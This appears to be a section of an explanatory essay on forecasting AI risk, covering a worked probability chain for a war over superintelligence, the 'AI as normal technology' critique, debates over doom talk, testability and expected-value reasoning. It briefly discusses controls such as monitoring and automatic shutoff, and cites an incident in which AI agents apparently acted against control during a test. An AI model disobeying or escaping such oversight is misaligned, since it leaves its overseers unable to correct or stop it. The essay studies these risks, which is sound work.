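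None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that an AI race will cause a war between great powers. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett came closer in a survey discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. They asked researchers to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe and to judge how likely different causes were, including war made worse by AI. If, for example, researchers gave war 15% and the total chance of a catastrophe was 10%, the chance of such a war would be 1.5%. That figure would still leave out every war from which humanity recovered. Burdette and Demelash call the risk of a preventive war over AI low, but they don't give a number.

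### A worked chain for war

Another way to estimate the chance of war is to divide the scenario into steps, give each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply. The values here are only illustrations:

| Step | Low values | High values |
|---|---|---|
| States race to superintelligence | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| One nears a decisive lead | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A rival attacks the project | 0.1 | 0.3 |
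| The attack becomes nuclear war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **All four** | **0.15%** | **4.3%** |

Each high value is at most three times the corresponding low value, but the high final result is 29 times the low one. The high result exceeds the 4% probability that FRI's superforecasters gave for nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity for any reason. Someone who holds the high values should therefore be able to explain why an AI race would be so unusually dangerous, though they might also be counting nuclear wars that kill fewer people.

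The steps are probably linked. Suppose there is an even chance that the low values are right, because the great powers still trust each other a little, and that the high ones are right, because they don't. The values would then be all low or all high, so we should multiply each set separately and average the two results, which gives 2.2%. Averaging the values at each step before multiplying gives only 1.2%, because it ignores this link. If we learned that a race had begun, deep distrust would become more likely, and we should raise our estimates for the later steps too.

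Links can also lower the result. Rivals would be more afraid to attack a data centre if doing so were very likely to lead to nuclear war, so the two values of 0.3 at the end of the high column may be hard to combine.

The chain describes only one path to war. If a crisis over Taiwan, a misattributed cyberattack and a false intelligence report each had an independent 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the total risk would be about 3% even with the low values for the chain, and almost all of it would come from these other paths.

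Dividing a scenario into more steps also tends to make it look less likely. The first section listed six conditions for a rival's intervention to end in a great war. Giving each a 70% chance, which seems generous, puts the chance of all six at about 12%. But if a government has already noticed a project, felt threatened by it and found no safer way out, the chance that it would risk war may well be above 70%.

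Finally, the 0.15% estimate is less precise than it looks. If each of the four low values could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from 0.009% to 2.4%. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates recommends investigating such uncertainty systematically and asking what would distinguish low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. For war, evidence about how much governments trust each other might be more useful than a more precise estimate. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* lets readers enter their own probabilities in a tree of threats and see which assumptions matter most.

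### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and people and institutions then have to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people adopt AI especially slowly.

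This delay would give people many chances to stay in control. A business can limit what an AI has access to, monitor it, and have it shut off automatically when it behaves oddly. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI would have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, so dangerous faults would usually show up early. They also doubt that competition always leads to carelessness. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi projects after serious accidents.

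If they are right, no country is likely to gain a sudden decisive lead. Reducing the second low value from 0.3 to 0.02 would cut the chance of war by that path to 0.01%. But governments act on what they believe, so a state could still attack a project that would never have produced a decisive lead. FAS points out that many other dangers would remain, including people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. This is roughly how a chatbot's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

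The argument about slow adoption is strongest for the wider economy. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion is disputed, but slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent one. The Hugging Face attack also counts against the argument about control, because it happened during a test, before anyone had given the agents an important job. However, the fault appeared before a much more capable system existed, and OpenAI responded to it, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

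### Is talk of doom a distraction?

Some critics object mainly to the attention these probabilities get. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about the future draws research and regulation away from discrimination, loss of privacy and violations of labour rights. Biddle adds that predictions of extinction are vague about how a language model would kill everyone.

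The complaint that warnings about existential risk distract from present harms is reasonable, since attention is limited, but the best-known test found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it without making them less worried about present harms. The experiments measured public opinion, though, not whether existential risk takes up legislative time that would otherwise go to present harms.

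Researchers also seem able to worry about both present harms and future catastrophes. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals, according to Portfolio. Portfolio also mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can think a disaster has a 10% chance of occurring and still worry more about something that is already happening.

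Another charge is that AI companies profit from the fear. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors, and strict rules could hurt small competitors more than large ones. But companies also have a reason to play down the danger, since frightened legislators might ban their products. Coxon claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her advice is sensible, but a profit motive can't explain why academics with no stake in the companies often give similar figures.

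### Can anyone test these claims?

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Nobody has comparable records or laws for superintelligence, so forecasters have only their own judgement. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that we can't even list all the possible events, let alone assign them probabilities.

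One reply is that a probability can express how confident a person is without being a measured frequency. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that this framework only requires a person's degrees of belief to be consistent with each other. A person could meet that requirement while believing the risk is 1% or 90%. *a case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that giving numbers still helps, because others can see how a forecaster's views change and who has been right before. This works for forecasts about AI's progress over the next few years, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast.

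However, parts of the scenarios can be tested. Researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, whether more capable models follow instructions less reliably, and whether monitoring catches models that disobey. Spies and historians may eventually learn whether states have sabotaged each other's projects. People who expect a disaster also have to count evidence against one. If the Hugging Face attack raised their estimate of the risk of losing control, years without such an attack should have lowered it at least slightly.

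*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests giving two numbers for a risk instead of one. For example, suppose a die has stars on one face and something else on two, and nobody has seen the other three. The evidence supports a belief of only 1/6 that it will land on stars, but the chance could plausibly be as high as 4/6. The gap shows how much we don't know. For a war over superintelligence, the gap would be very wide, and a single figure such as 2% would not show it.

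### Acting on a small probability

People often take precautions against unlikely disasters. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, a 0.15% chance of one means 1.5 million expected deaths. A hotline or inspection agreement that halved the risk would save an expected 750,000 lives and cost a tiny fraction of what an army does. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue along these lines in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that officials should prepare now for a crisis they can't predict. Preparing is usually cheap, and a government can stop if the danger fades.

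Officials make a mistake when they treat a small chance of catastrophe as a certainty. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that after the September 11 attacks in 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney said the United States had to respond to a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. A government that applied this rule to AI would bomb many data centres that posed no threat.

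Expected-value reasoning also goes wrong when people count only the danger they want to prevent. Suppose a strike on a rival's laboratory would reduce the chance of human extinction from 1% to 0.9%. With eight billion people alive, that would save an expected eight million lives. But if the strike also added two percentage points to the chance of a war that would kill a billion people, it would cause an expected 20 million deaths.

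Someone who also counted all the people who might live in the future could still favour the strike. With stakes that large, however, almost any invented probability can justify almost anything. Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) illustrates the problem with an unarmed thief who talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. Supporters of a race can argue equally well from a small chance that a rival would dominate everyone forever, so this kind of argument can't settle whether to race or stop.

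Even people with similar estimates may want different policies. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers wanted faster progress and 34% wanted slower. In a newer survey, more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Different samples or questions may explain some of the change.

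A low forecast may already assume that precautions will be taken, so it doesn't by itself justify doing nothing. As a reader of Hanania pointed out, some optimists probably assume that governments will restrict dangerous AI. For example, a forecaster might see an 80% chance of effective controls, with a 1% risk of catastrophe with them and a 20% risk without them. The overall forecast would be 4.8%. If officials decided from that number that controls were unnecessary, the risk would rise to 20%.
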